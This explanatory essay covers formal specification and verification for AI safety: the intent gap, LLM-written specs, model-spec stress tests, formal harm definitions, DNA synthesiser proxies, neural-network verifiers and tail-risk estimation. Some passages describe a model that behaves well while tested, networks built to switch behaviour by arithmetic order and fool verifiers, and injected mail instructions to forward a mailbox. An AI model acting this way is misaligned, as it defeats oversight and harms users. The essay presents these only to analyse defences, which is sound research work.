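Software specifications often fail to capture what the people who wrote them wanted. IronFleet's specification allowed a server to carry out the same request twice. *Intent Formalization* (Lahiri, 2026) uses the term "intent gap" for the difference between what a user means and what a program does. Its example is a request to remove duplicates from a list. If the list is 1, 2, 3, 2, 4, one user may want 1, 2, 3, 4 and another may want 1, 3, 4. A programmer can specify either result exactly, but only the user knows which one she meant.

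Experts overlook such gaps too. Lahiri describes a specification that the language model GPT-4 wrote for a program that finds the elements two lists have in common. It required every element of the result to appear in both lists and the result to contain no duplicates. Expert reviewers had labelled it "strong", yet a program that always returns an empty list satisfies it. An automated check exposed the gap by altering correct outputs and testing whether the specification still accepted them.

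The problem matters for AI guarantees partly because AI may write many of the specifications. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the 2024 proposal for guaranteed safe AI, expects AI assistants to help people write both world models and safety specifications. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?*, tested how well language models write specifications for 1,403 short C programs from programming contests, 903 of which gave wrong answers. Three models received each program and the contest's description of the problem, with no hint about whether the program was right, and wrote a specification for a verifier to check. A faithful specification should make verification fail if the program is faulty.

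Only about a quarter of the faulty programs got a well-formed specification that passed the team's tests for faithfulness. Depending on the model, between 33 and 83 of the 903 faulty programs passed verification. For every model, the specification in more than half of these cases reproduced the program's mistake rather than just being too weak.

A specification that copies the code is easier to prove, even when the code is correct. One correct program used a short formula to count the cells in a growing diamond pattern. Given only the code, GPT-5.5 repeated the formula as the specification, and the verifier completed the proof at once. Given the problem description as well, it wrote a specification that followed the description's step-by-step definition of the pattern. This was arguably more faithful, but the verifier couldn't complete the proof. A developer who keeps whichever specification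 verifies would have kept the one copied from the code.

The figure of a quarter is probably too low. Wang and colleagues' tests could not classify 303 of the 727 well-formed specifications that GPT-5.5 wrote for faulty programs, and the team had switched off the models' extended reasoning. *How Powerful Are LLMs in Generating Formal Program Specifications?* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a more favourable picture, although its main result looks just as poor. It tested models on 164 small programming tasks in a proof language called Rocq. For each specification, a model tried to prove that the specification accepted a large set of correct outputs, and then that it accepted some wrong ones. The best model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, wrote specifications that passed on 28 percent of the tasks. But when the same model tried to prove that specifications written by human experts accepted the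 correct outputs, it succeeded for only 30 percent of them. Much of the shortfall therefore seems to come from the difficulty of finding proofs. When the models did write bad specifications, it was usually because they wrote invalid Rocq, not because they misunderstood the task.

Passing tests doesn't make a specification adequate either. In *Beyond Type-checking*, Nair, Liu and colleagues (2026) constructed a specification that accepts every correct output in a test set and rejects every wrong one, but whose precondition excludes all the inputs the program has to handle. A proof that a program meets this specification would be vacuous, because it would cover none of those inputs. The researchers built it as a demonstration and don't claim that models often make this mistake.

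Software specifications are also subject to the intent gap, but people can usually tell whether a particular result is right once they see it. If two lists share three elements and the program returns none, everyone will agree that the result is wrong. Lahiri describes a tool, TiCoder, that relies on this ability. It finds small examples on which candidate programs give different results and asks the user which results are right. In one study, 15 professional developers judged AI-written code correctly 84 percent of the time with the tool and 40 percent without it. The tool works only if users have a definite answer for most of the examples.

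### Written rules for AI behaviour

Definite answers are harder to get about how an AI system should treat people. Several AI companies set out rules for this in documents called model specs or constitutions, and train their models to follow them. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) searched for situations that such rules don't settle. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values that Anthropic's Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Language models then wrote requests in which an assistant could not fully serve both values in a pair. In one, a user who is about to address the board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that a move to the cloud will definitely halve IT costs.

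The team selected about 300,000 of more than 410,000 such requests, keeping those that differed enough from one another. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all since superseded, answered them. For each request, Claude 4 Opus wrote a scale from 0 (strongly opposes a value) to 6 (strongly favours it), which the team used to score the twelve answers automatically. At least two models differed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged on over 70,000.

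Differences between companies' models may reflect different aims rather than a vague document, so Zhang and colleagues looked separately at five OpenAI models, all meant to follow the same published spec. Three models from different companies judged by majority vote whether each answer complied. The judges found no clearly compliant answer in 0.7 percent of the scenarios where the five models' answers were most alike, and in 9.7 percent of those where the answers differed most. If five very different answers all break the rules, there may be no answer that follows them. In one such case, OpenAI's spec told models to assume the user's best intentions but also restricted dangerous information, so a model broke one of the rules whether it helped or refused.

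The judges often disagreed too. Any two of them gave the same verdict on 68 to 77 percent of answers. Fleiss' kappa, a measure of agreement that is 0 at chance level and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.42. In one scenario, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change but still prepared the children for college, and the model supplied one. OpenAI's o3 rated the answer compliant on the grounds that nothing in it was false, while Claude 4 Sonnet rated it noncompliant on the grounds that leaving out well-established theories made it inaccurate. They disagreed about whether someone can mislead by omission, which any exact definition of deception would have to settle.

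The rules are less vague in ordinary use than these numbers suggest. Zhang and colleagues designed the requests to be hard, but all five OpenAI models still complied in 76 percent of a random sample. The judges were also language models, which make mistakes, although the team checked their disagreements and attributes most of them to different readings of the rules. And OpenAI wrote its spec for readers who can use judgement, not for a verifier. The study shows that the rules could not serve as a formal specification as they stood, but it leaves open whether someone could write a better one.

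### A formal definition of harm

People have in fact defined harm exactly. Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, offer a definition meant partly for disputes about autonomous systems. It needs a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. It also needs a utility function u, which scores each outcome from 0 to 1 according to how good it is for the person concerned, and a default utility d, with which to compare what actually happened. An action x with outcome o harms the person if:

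- u(o) < d, and
- there are an alternative action x′ and a better outcome o′ such that doing x rather than x′ caused o rather than o′.

To check the second condition, we ask whether o′ would have followed if x′ had occurred instead of x. We may hold some other facts fixed as they actually were, which allows for cases in which one cause acts before another can produce the same outcome. If a man dies of a heart attack a moment before a cannonball would have killed him, the heart attack still harmed him.

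Beckers and colleagues apply this to a self-driving car that finds a stationary car in its path. It will hit that car in eight seconds, but the standard allows its driver, Bob, ten seconds to take over. The self-driving car steers into the safety fence instead, injuring Bob. Let the utility be 1 if Bob is unhurt, 0.5 if he hits the fence and 0 if he hits the stationary car, and let the default be 1. Bob's utility of 0.5 is below the default. If we hold fixed that he never hit the stationary car, he would have been unhurt without the swerve, so the swerve harmed him.

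The manufacturer can reply that doing nothing would have been worse. The definition allows for this reply, because it counts a harm as "strict" only if the alternative would not have led to something even worse. Bob answers that the car should have alerted him, since he could have steered around the obstacle. If the model includes alerting Bob as a third option, and he is right about his driving, the harm is strict. The definition shows that Bob and the manufacturer disagree about which options belong in the model, but it doesn't determine which ones do.

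The choice of default is just as open. Suppose a customer decides not to tip a waiter. In the United States, where waiters depend on tips, a natural default includes the tip, so the customer has harmed the waiter. In a European country where nobody expects a tip, he hasn't. The causal model and the utilities are the same in both places. Beckers and colleagues give no general method for choosing the default, and they regard this flexibility as an advantage.

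Having to specify the inputs to this definition of harm helps two parties arguing about an accident see where they differ. But a verifier needs all the inputs in advance, for every situation in which the system might be used. Beckers and colleagues expect the causal models to have few variables, which is reasonable for one car and one fence. To apply their definition to a chatbot, we would have to say what every user was entitled to expect. For example, we would have to decide whether the parent who wanted a curriculum without evolution was entitled to a warning that some colleges might expect applicants to know about it. People who disagree about whether the answer was harmful will disagree about the warning for the same reasons.

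This is not the only exact definition. In *Counterfactual harm*, Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare what someone did with a default action instead of a default utility. They argue that the two definitions are closely related in simple cases. Beckers and colleagues describe a case where the results differ. A doctor follows the guidelines and prescribes a drug, and the patient has a rare allergic reaction far worse than the original illness. If following the guidelines is the default action, the doctor did no harm under the definition in *Counterfactual harm*, but Beckers and colleagues think the doctor clearly harmed the patient, though by accident. Harm therefore has exact definitions, but none that everyone accepts, and applying them still requires disputed judgements as inputs, such as the choice of default.

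### The DNA synthesiser

Engineers can sometimes avoid the problem by proving a proxy property, an exact condition that stands in for a harm they can't state exactly. The standard example is a DNA synthesiser, a machine that makes DNA to order. Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro argued in 2023 that powerful AI should operate only through systems with proofs of safety, such as synthesisers that provably can't make certain pathogens.

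Critics thought they were promising much more. Andrew Dickson assumed that such a proof would have to establish whether any given DNA sequence could harm people. He argued that the only precise way to predict this would be to simulate a whole human body over several years. In 2022, one of the most advanced simulations of living matter covered a single, very simple cell for 20 minutes. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, also thought the proposal required a proof that the DNA is safe for humans. He said this would take roughly a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Hatfield-Dodds is not opposed to formal methods, and has maintained Hypothesis, a widely used tool for testing whether programs have stated properties.

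Omohundro replied that he and Tegmark had assumed that people, perhaps a biosafety board, would draw up a list of approved sequences, and that the machine would refuse to make anything else. He said they had never proposed to compute which sequences are harmful. On this reading, Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds are right that nobody can compute harmfulness, but the machine only has to compare an order with a list, which is as exact as anything in seL4. People would still have to grant permissions wisely, because the proof, like seL4's integrity theorem, doesn't cover that.

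Hatfield-Dodds has a more general complaint about proofs that rely on a world model, which also applies here: "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". An approved list does move the problem from the machine to the board, but the board is better able to handle it. Its members can spend weeks on a difficult sequence, consult specialists and change their minds, while a machine has to decide at once, perhaps on an order that an AI system has designed to get past it.

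The proxy's errors depend on the kind of list. Suppose customers order 10,000 different sequences in a year, and three of them are dangerous. A list of forbidden sequences that includes two of the three stops those two, lets the third through and blocks no harmless orders. A list of approved sequences with 9,000 harmless entries stops all three, but also 997 harmless orders. The proof about the machine can be equally good in both cases. Tegmark and Omohundro's original phrase, "certain pathogens", suggests a forbidden list, which misses any danger that nobody has thought to include. Omohundro's approved list avoids this, but someone has to review every new sequence before a laboratory can use it, and new sequences are much of what researchers want.

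Ammann suggests a condition that would not require a person to review each sequence. A virus needs a particular ability before it can infect people, and her machine would make a sequence only if a model showed that nothing the sequence encodes could supply that ability. Verifiers call such a model a sound overapproximation. It allows at least everything that can really happen, so whatever is safe in the model is safe in reality. The model does not have to predict how ill anyone would become, so it does not need Dickson's simulation of the whole body. Ammann accepts that the condition would also block some useful gene therapies, and that no one can yet check it.

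Her condition is also narrower than "harmless". Dickson had pointed out that DNA can hurt people without involving a virus, and a test for infection doesn't cover those harms. The guarantee would therefore be narrow rather than brittle, and a better biological model would not help unless someone also added a condition for those other harms.

### Misinformation

Dickson's other example is a chatbot that comes with a proof that it will never misinform anyone. He notes that its developer can't know where an answer will end up. A user might post it on social media, put it in a political speech or email it to a stranger, so it is unclear whose mind the developer would have to model. The content is also hard to specify, because a genuine photograph can mislead people when someone presents it out of context.

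The proxies that work for DNA work poorly here. A developer could forbid a list of known falsehoods, but each can be reworded in endless ways, and new falsehoods appear every day. She could require every sentence to match an approved source, but true sentences can mislead by what they leave out, which is what Claude 4 Sonnet objected to in the homeschool curriculum. Approving whole answers in advance, as the clinic did with its ten, would work, but the chatbot could no longer answer questions that nobody had foreseen, and answering those is most of the reason for having a chatbot.

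A proxy for harm is easier to define for DNA because much of the danger lies in the sequence itself, and a dangerous virus is dangerous whoever orders it. The effect of a sentence depends far more on the reader. Suppose a chatbot correctly states the adult dose of a painkiller. The answer helps an adult, but it endangers a child if a parent asked and forgot to mention who the medicine was for. No condition on the text alone can separate the two cases, because the text is the same. A proxy would have to include facts about the reader that the chatbot often doesn't have.

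Ammann largely concedes the point. She does not think the approach is promising for chatbots, because natural language is so open that specifying safety formally seems intractable. She recommends it for problems such as managing electrical grids and supply chains, where people understand the system well and can state which conditions it must avoid without describing everything they want. She argues that many such narrow applications could add up to broad protection. Hatfield-Dodds objects that advocates talk about closed, well-understood domains when asked whether guarantees are feasible, and about the dangers of powerful general AI when asked why guarantees matter. He admits that these are often different advocates, but a proof about an electrical grid still does not address the fear of being manipulated by a chatbot.

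Ammann also argues that specifying what people want is just as hard in other approaches to AI safety, and that a formal specification at least lets outsiders inspect the attempt. Zhang and colleagues' study supports her second claim. They could check compliance only with OpenAI's rules, because no other company had published a detailed spec at the time, and they could find the contradictions because the rules were public. But the benefit depends on the developer stating the exact property. The maker of a DNA synthesiser might prove that the machine produces only sequences on a board's list as of a certain date. If the maker advertises this as proof that the machine can't produce anything dangerous, customers have no reason to ask who sat on the board or when it last revised the list.

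## Proofs about learned components that nobody designed

Even when people agree on an exact property, someone has to prove that the system has it. The seL4 team could do this because people had written the kernel in parts and knew what each part was for. Nobody decides what the parts of a neural network are for, because training sets its weights. An engineer can read every weight and still not know why the network gives the answers it does. A guarantee about the network might therefore be brittle, too weak to be useful, or too hard to prove.

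### Invariants

Even a small kernel can pass through far more states than anyone could check one by one. Proofs avoid checking each state by using invariants, which are facts that hold at the start and that every operation preserves. Suppose a kernel keeps a queue of programs waiting to run, and each entry points to the next and previous ones. One invariant is that whenever entry A points forward to B, B points back to A. If this holds at the start and every operation preserves it, it still holds after a million operations in any order. The length of the proof therefore depends on the number of operations in the code, not on the number of states the kernel can reach.

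Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants about seL4. A simple one is that only the idle thread, which runs when nothing else is ready, is ever in the idle state. Others connect distant parts of the kernel. For example, if one object in memory refers to another, the kernel can always find the first from the second. It relies on this to remove leftover references when it deletes an object.

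About 80 percent of the properties that the seL4 team proved concern invariants. The team spent eleven person-years on seL4's own proof. Linking the abstract specification to the executable one took eight of those, and 80 percent of that time, or about 6.4 person-years, went into invariants. Linking the executable specification to the C code took less than three person-years, partly because the team could avoid proving invariants about the C code.

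The team also designed the kernel to keep the invariants manageable. An invariant about a queue takes a lot of work to prove because a stray write anywhere in the kernel could break it, so the proof has to cover the whole kernel. The designers kept interrupts switched off except at a few chosen points, so that other code would not run while a queue was half updated. They also gave up some features of C, such as jumps with "goto" and calls through function pointers. While proving the first link, they made about 500 changes to the two specifications, about half to fix bugs and the rest to make the proof easier.

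### Bounds in place of invariants

A neural network is a calculation in which each unit, or neuron, multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds them up and usually applies a simple function to the sum. A common choice is ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. To verify a network f, an engineer chooses a set of inputs X and a condition on the output, and a verifier tries to prove that f(x) meets the condition for every x in X. Most verifiers work out, layer by layer, what values the neurons could take.

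The simplest method is interval arithmetic, which records the lowest and highest possible value of each neuron. Suppose x lies between 0 and 1, and a network uses two separate neurons to compute relu(x) − relu(x), which is always 0. Interval arithmetic puts each neuron between 0 and 1, so it puts the difference between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range contains the true answer but is wider than necessary, because the method doesn't record that the two neurons are always equal. If the output has to stay below 0.4, the verifier can't prove that it does, even though no input violates the requirement.

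A better verifier records how each neuron depends on the input. When x is between 0 and 1, relu(x) is just x, so the difference is x − x = 0. If x can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, relu has a bend at zero and no single straight line describes it. The verifier can still enclose it between two lines:

ax ≤ relu(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2, for any slope a between 0 and 1.

The difference is then at most (x + 1)/2 − ax. If a is 0 or 1, this bound can reach 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. If a is 1/2, the bound is 1/2 for every x. The verifier α,β-CROWN searches for slopes that make such bounds tighter. It won the 2026 round of an annual contest, according to *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026).

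A bound of 1/2 still isn't enough to prove that the output stays below 0.4, but the verifier can prove this by splitting the problem into two cases. When x is negative, both neurons output 0, and when x is positive, both output x, so the difference is exactly 0 in both cases. But a network in which n neurons could be on either side of the bend may need as many as 2ⁿ cases, which is more than 10⁹⁰ for 300 neurons.

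Probably no method avoids this explosion for every network. In *Reluplex* (2017), Guy Katz and colleagues proved that verifying relu networks is NP-complete, so a fast method for all of them would also yield fast methods for thousands of other problems for which researchers have found none in decades. One of the contest's benchmarks, inspired by their construction, turns logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle asks whether some assignment of true and false to up to 100 variables satisfies a formula. The network's output can reach 1 only if such an assignment exists, so a verifier that was fast on all such networks would also solve all such puzzles quickly.

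This result does not explain why networks are harder to verify than kernels, because verifying programs in general is harder still. No algorithm can determine whether an arbitrary program ever stops, yet the seL4 team proved that every call to its kernel does. Results like these concern the hardest cases, and seL4 was not one of them, because its programmers had reasons for what they wrote and could turn those reasons into invariants. A network has no such reasons behind it, so the verifier has to discover any regularity that the proof needs, such as two neurons always being equal, and its bounds are loose wherever it fails to.

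### Which networks people can verify

In the 2026 contest, thirteen tools attempted 3,373 problems in the main track. α,β-CROWN settled 3,164 of them, or 94 percent. It proved the property in 1,982 cases and found a counterexample in the other 1,182. Ladner and colleagues describe networks with anything from about a hundred parameters to 138 million:

| What the network does | Parameters | Input values | What the verifier tries to prove |
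|---|---|---|---|
| Advises aircraft how to avoid collisions | 13,000 | 5 | The advice meets a condition for whole ranges of flight states |
| Sorts sentences for a chatbot | 4,000 | 30 | Every point in a box around some paraphrases gets the same label |
| Classifies small images (a vision transformer) | 68,000 to 76,000 | 3,072 | The label stays correct if each value changes by up to 1/255 |
| Classifies large photographs | 138 million | 150,528 | The label stays correct if one pixel, or up to all of them, changes slightly |

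The overall score of 94 percent is weak evidence about the largest network, which accounted for only 18 problems. α,β-CROWN left 209 problems unsolved, which could include all 18. Progress on small networks is clearer. Early attempts to verify the collision-avoidance networks took from seconds to days per problem, and some never finished, while the contest now allows 116 seconds per problem.

Language models are much larger and can have hundreds of billions of parameters, according to *On the Verification of ML Systems and Models* by Dolcetti, Arceri and colleagues. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds says that model weights are "completely intractable to reason about", and that even a model with a few billion weights is far too large for verification tools to be useful. The contest supports his point about scale. It has included transformers, the type of network behind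 chatbots, but the ones in the table have only two or three layers and classify about 60 percent of images correctly. Their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify.

Choosing what to prove would still be difficult with a smaller model. The aircraft networks have five inputs with a physical meaning, so an engineer can describe a whole region of situations and require suitable advice throughout it. A photograph has thousands of inputs that mean nothing individually. Nobody can define a pedestrian in terms of pixels, so engineers usually take one test image and prove that small changes to it do not change the label. These guarantees are narrow however good the verifier is, because the next photograph the camera takes will almost certainly not be among the images they cover. *Science of Safe AI* (2025), the report of a workshop for researchers funded by the US National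 Science Foundation, adds that these small numerical changes are unlike the effects of rain and fog on a real camera.

One benchmark avoids this by adding a second network. Its controller uses camera images to keep an aircraft on a taxiway. The researchers placed an image generator in front of the controller, so the combined network takes the aircraft's position, its heading and two numbers that represent the surroundings. An engineer can then require safe steering for a whole range of positions. But the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, and it assumes that the real camera's images are among them. The guarantee is therefore broader but more brittle, because this assumption could fail without warning, for example on a wet day.

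The sentence classifiers in the table are the closest the contest comes to a guarantee about chatbots. One concerns medical questions and the other people asking whether they are talking to a machine. A language model first turns each sentence into 30 numbers. The benchmark's designers generated paraphrases of a sentence, drew the smallest box containing all the paraphrases' numbers, and asked verifiers to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the right label. A paraphrase that nobody generated may fall outside the box. The proof also doesn't cover the language model, where most of the interpretation happens.

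Engineers can also train networks to be easier to verify, which is the closest counterpart to designing a kernel for proof. Konstantin Kaulen, one of the contest's organisers, trained image classifiers this way and tried to verify each of them on 10,000 test images. One classifier, trained to tolerate changes of up to 2/255 in each pixel value, labelled 83.5 percent of the images correctly, and α,β-CROWN could prove that 66 percent kept their correct label under every such change. A network with the same basic design, trained to tolerate changes of up to 8/255, labelled 57 percent correctly, and 35 percent could be proved robust to those larger changes. Widening the first network raised its accuracy to 85 percent, but the share of images with a proof fell to 60 percent, and the share still undecided after 1,000 seconds rose from 7 to 14 percent. The seL4 team also had to accept some restrictions,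 but its kernel remained about as fast as comparable unverified ones.

### Explaining a network to shorten the proof

Another possibility is to work out how a network functions after training, and so supply the kind of explanation that seL4's designers had from the start. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability look for such explanations. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross and colleagues (2024) used them to prove how accurate some very small transformers, trained to pick the largest of K numbers, are at that task.

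The most direct way to prove a network's accuracy is to run it on every possible input. If the input is four numbers from 0 to 63, there are 64⁴ possibilities, or about 16.8 million. This gives the exact accuracy without requiring any understanding of how the network works, but ten numbers would give more than 10¹⁸ possible inputs, which is too many to run.

Understanding the network can make the proof much shorter. In this type of transformer, one part determines how much weight each number in the list gets, and another, the OV circuit, converts the weighted numbers into an answer. Suppose an analyst finds that a larger number always gets far more weight than a smaller one, and that the OV circuit copies whichever number gets the most weight. In the simplest case, where the weights depend only on the numbers themselves, she can check the first claim by comparing 2,016 pairs of numbers. The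 second claim takes 64 checks. If both hold by a wide enough margin, the network is right on all 16.8 million inputs.

Real networks are less tidy, but Gross and colleagues found what they call preliminary evidence that their proofs became more efficient as they understood more. They also found that the tightness of a bound indicates how faithful the explanation is. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method in general terms. A program takes the network's weights and a proposed explanation, and returns a worst-case bound on accuracy with a proof that the bound holds. A mistaken explanation therefore loosens the bound but can't make it false. An analyst who misunderstands the network might prove only that it is right at least 10 percent of the time when the true figure is 99 percent. Her guarantee would be nearly useless, but relying on it would do no harm.

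The transformers in this experiment had a single layer and lacked several components that language models have. Even so, the team could not shorten the part of the proof about the OV circuit by much. The main obstacle was what they call "compounding structureless errors". An explanation never accounts for all of a network's weights, and the proven bound has to cover the worst case for the rest. Suppose 100 unexplained terms are each either 0.01 or −0.01. If their signs are unrelated, most of them cancel and the total is typically about 0.1. Unless the cancellation is proved, the bound has to allow for a total of 1, ten times as much. If this happens at three successive stages and the errors multiply, the final allowance is a thousand times too large.

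A network can contain thousands of small terms that serve no purpose. Even if each one is harmless, together they can make a bound too loose to prove a property that is true. Programs rarely have this problem, because programmers don't usually leave such terms in their code.

### Rounding errors and faulty verifiers

So far we have treated the network as an exact mathematical function, but computers round their results. In the 32-bit arithmetic that many networks use, 100,000,000 + 1 equals 100,000,000, because the format cannot store enough digits. So (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 is 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 is 1. Different chips and software libraries add numbers in different orders, so the same network can give different outputs on different machines.

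Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, distinguish theoretical soundness from practical soundness. A verifier is theoretically sound if its bounds always contain the network's exact output, and practically sound if they always contain the output that the deployed network computes. They prove that, for interval analysis and its variants, theoretical soundness doesn't imply practical soundness. They also built networks that detect the order or precision of a machine's arithmetic and change their behavior accordingly. These networks misled every verifier they tested.

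A designer could build the sum above into such a network as a switch that makes the network misbehave when the result is 0. In exact arithmetic the result is always 1, so a theoretically sound verifier would correctly prove that the exact network never misbehaves. But on a machine that adds 100,000,000 and 1 first, the network would always misbehave. A single false assumption about arithmetic is enough to void the whole guarantee, and the user gets no warning.

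Ordinary training is unlikely to produce a switch like this. If a verifier proves that the correct label always leads by two points, and rounding can shift the scores by at most a thousandth of a point, the conclusion still holds. Hatfield-Dodds therefore overstates the problem when he says that treating rounded numbers as exact makes the conclusions "completely irrelevant". But someone has to establish how much rounding can shift the scores on the machine being used, and Szász and colleagues argue that practical soundness takes far more computation than theoretical soundness.

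The contest's organisers had the same problem with counterexamples. They used to accept a counterexample that came within a small tolerance of violating the property, so one tool could prove a property, another could "disprove" it, and both could count as correct. In 2026 the organisers began checking counterexamples using fixed versions of the software and no tolerance on the inputs. A developer could similarly fix the chip, the library and the order of operations, and claim the property only for that combination, much as seL4's proofs apply to particular processors.

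The verifier is also part of the trusted computing base. A separate program can recheck seL4's proofs. The contest doesn't require proofs that can be rechecked this way, although Ladner and colleagues name them as a longer-term goal. In the main track, eight of the thirteen tools gave at least one answer that the organisers marked as wrong or lacking a valid counterexample. α,β-CROWN gave one such answer, and Vibecheck, which came second, gave none. Two researchers had the AI system Claude Code write Vibecheck over two months.

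These counts are weak evidence that a verifier is sound, because a false claim that a property holds goes unnoticed unless another tool finds a counterexample. SobolBox, for instance, samples a network's outputs and searches for extreme values. Its developer says its positive verdicts are not proofs, yet it received credit for 204 of them and had only two answers marked wrong.

### Estimating rare failures

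If a network is too large to verify, estimating how often it fails may be more realistic. Testing it on random inputs is a poor way to measure rare failures. If a million tests produce no failures, we can be 95 percent confident only that the failure rate is below about three in a million, so a system that answers a billion requests could still fail about 3,000 times.

A proposal in the Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* is to estimate the rate from the network's internal workings, without having to find an input on which it fails. The center, a non-profit research group, imagines an AI engineering assistant M that must never suggest anything catastrophic. A detector C returns 1 if a suggestion is catastrophic and 0 if it isn't. The aim is to estimate

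Pr(C(M(x)) = 1), for x drawn from a distribution D of requests.

Suppose the detector reacts only when 20 features of a suggestion are all extreme, and each is extreme in one case out of 100. If the features are independent, the probability that all 20 are extreme is (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰, which is too small to measure by testing.

One version of the method tracks the distribution of the neurons' values from layer to layer. It approximates each layer by a bell curve in many dimensions, recording the neurons' means, their variances and how they vary together (their covariances). In the example from interval arithmetic, suppose x follows a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Each relu(x) then has a mean of about 0.40 and a variance of about 0.34. Because the two neurons always move together, their covariance is also 0.34, so their difference has mean 0 and variance 0.34 + 0.34 − 2 × 0.34 =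 0. The method therefore shows that the answer is always 0, which interval arithmetic could not.

But the bell curve is only an approximation. With these figures, it gives relu(x) about a one-in-four chance of being negative, which is impossible. An estimate like this can be wrong in either direction, whereas a sound verifier's bounds may be loose but always hold.

The center's researchers also describe a version that breaks each layer into independent features. It has trouble with rare events for a different reason, which is that it chooses features that describe the network's typical behaviour well, and a feature that matters only in a catastrophe adds almost nothing to that description. They regard finding a better criterion for choosing features as a major open question. They also report that none of their methods has yet done better than importance sampling, an older technique that tests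 inputs more likely to cause a failure and then corrects the estimate for that bias.

This research is worth continuing because a model with harmful aims might recognise when people are testing it and behave well until they stop, so testers might never see it misbehave. But if the model would misjudge its situation once in a trillion requests, an estimate based on its internal workings could in principle reveal this. A rough estimate would be enough, because a harmless model would cause a complicated catastrophe by accident far less often than a model that sometimes chooses to cause one.

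The 10⁻⁴⁰ figure in this case assumes that the 20 features are independent. If a model sometimes decides to cause harm, that decision could make all 20 extreme together, and the true probability could be as high as 1 in 100. A good method would have to detect the common cause, and nobody has shown that one can do so reliably in a large network. The Alignment Research Center also concedes that nobody knows how to build the detector.

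An estimate can therefore be much tighter than a proved bound, but only because it assumes things that a proof would not. If the 100 unexplained terms in a small transformer are unrelated, an estimate of 0.1 is more informative than a bound of 1. If they are related, the estimate is wrong, though the bound still holds. Gross and colleagues suggest relaxing worst-case proofs toward such estimates to stop the proofs' errors from compounding. The result might be useful for networks that no verifier can handle, but it would be more brittle than a proof.

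### Finding and fixing the cause of a failure

When the seL4 team could not complete a step of the proof, someone could read the code it concerned and see what was wrong. Most of the defects the team found in the C code were typing errors, misreadings of the specification or places someone had forgotten to update. In one place, the code compared a value with 0, but the hardware used 255 to signal that no interrupt was waiting.

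A failed proof about a network is less informative than a failed proof about ordinary software. If the verifier runs out of time, the property may be false, or it may be true but the verifier's bounds are too loose to prove it. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the engineer has an input that produces the wrong output, such as a photograph with slightly altered pixels. But she has no faulty line to correct, because many weights contributed to that output and most of them also contribute to others. She can train the network further on the counterexample, but this may change its behaviour on other inputs.

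The old proofs don't carry over to the retrained network either, since they concern the old weights. Dolcetti and colleagues note that verification has to be repeated whenever the model changes. For a small network, this takes little effort because the work is automatic. The time limits for all 3,373 problems in the contest's main track add up to 132 hours of computing per tool, whereas repairing seL4's proof after one change to its permissions took a person-year. But the repeated check covers only the inputs that the engineer specified, so it can't detect new faults outside them.

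Faults in the assumptions are easier to trace. The verifier Agate had 955 answers marked wrong in the contest, and its author found a last-minute bug in the code that wrote out counterexamples and has since fixed it. An engineer who discovers that two machines add numbers in different orders can specify one order. These are faults in software that people wrote, and the network's lack of structure doesn't make them harder to repair. That lack of structure does make a deliberate switch like the one described above harder to spot. A reviewer might question an unexplained 100,000,000 in a short program but is unlikely to notice it among millions of weights.

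## Environments that contain people and other agents

AI systems act among people, who have their own aims and react to what the systems do. Kernels also face hostile users, and seL4's integrity theorem covers every program such a user could run. Since a proof can account for attackers, it is not obvious that the presence of customers should rule out proofs about AI systems.

The answer depends on what the proved property is about. The guarantee has the form

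for every environment e in E, the run of S in e satisfies P.

The proof shows that a system S has a property P in every environment in a set E. An environment is everything that S interacts with, including how those things would respond to anything S might do. A larger E makes the guarantee stronger. When S is a kernel and P is integrity, E can contain every user program, because the kernel controls which memory each program can change.

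Many properties people want from AI concern what happens after the system produces an output. Someone reads an answer and acts on it, and the system doesn't control that step. If the set of environments E contained every possible reader, the guarantee would be false, just as no car can be proved safe among drivers who may do anything. To make it true, the developer has to replace E with a smaller set M, which models how people behave. The guarantee then applies only if real people behave in one of the ways M allows.

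### A mail agent

Engineers building an AI agent to handle a company's mail might want to prove that it sends messages only to addresses on a list. They could put a short program between the agent and the mail server that compares each recipient with the list and discards the message if there is no match. They can then prove this property whatever the recipients do. A recipient may reply with lies, or with instructions to forward the whole mailbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to obey, the program discards the message because the stranger isn't on the list. The proof requires only that nothing in the incoming mail can change the list or get around the program.

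Suppose the engineers want to prove that nobody can defraud a customer through the agent's mail. A criminal posing as a manager asks the agent to tell customers that the company has a new bank account. One customer calls to check and loses nothing. Another pays his next bill into the criminal's account. The agent sent both customers the same message, so the engineers cannot prove that both are safe unless the agent never sends such messages.

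The engineers could assume that every customer checks new bank details by telephone. They might then be able to prove the property, but the guarantee would no longer apply if even one customer failed to check. If 100 customers each have an independent 98 percent chance of checking, the chance that all of them check is about 13 percent.

They could also look for a stricter condition on the messages themselves, for example that the agent never sends bank details other than those in a file that only two employees can change. This condition holds for every possible customer and prevents the fraud just described, but not one in which the agent asks customers to pay in gift vouchers. A guarantee about the system's own interface therefore tends to be narrower but less brittle than one about outcomes. Adding conditions at the interface makes it less narrow without requiring any assumptions about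 customers.

### How software developers specify an environment

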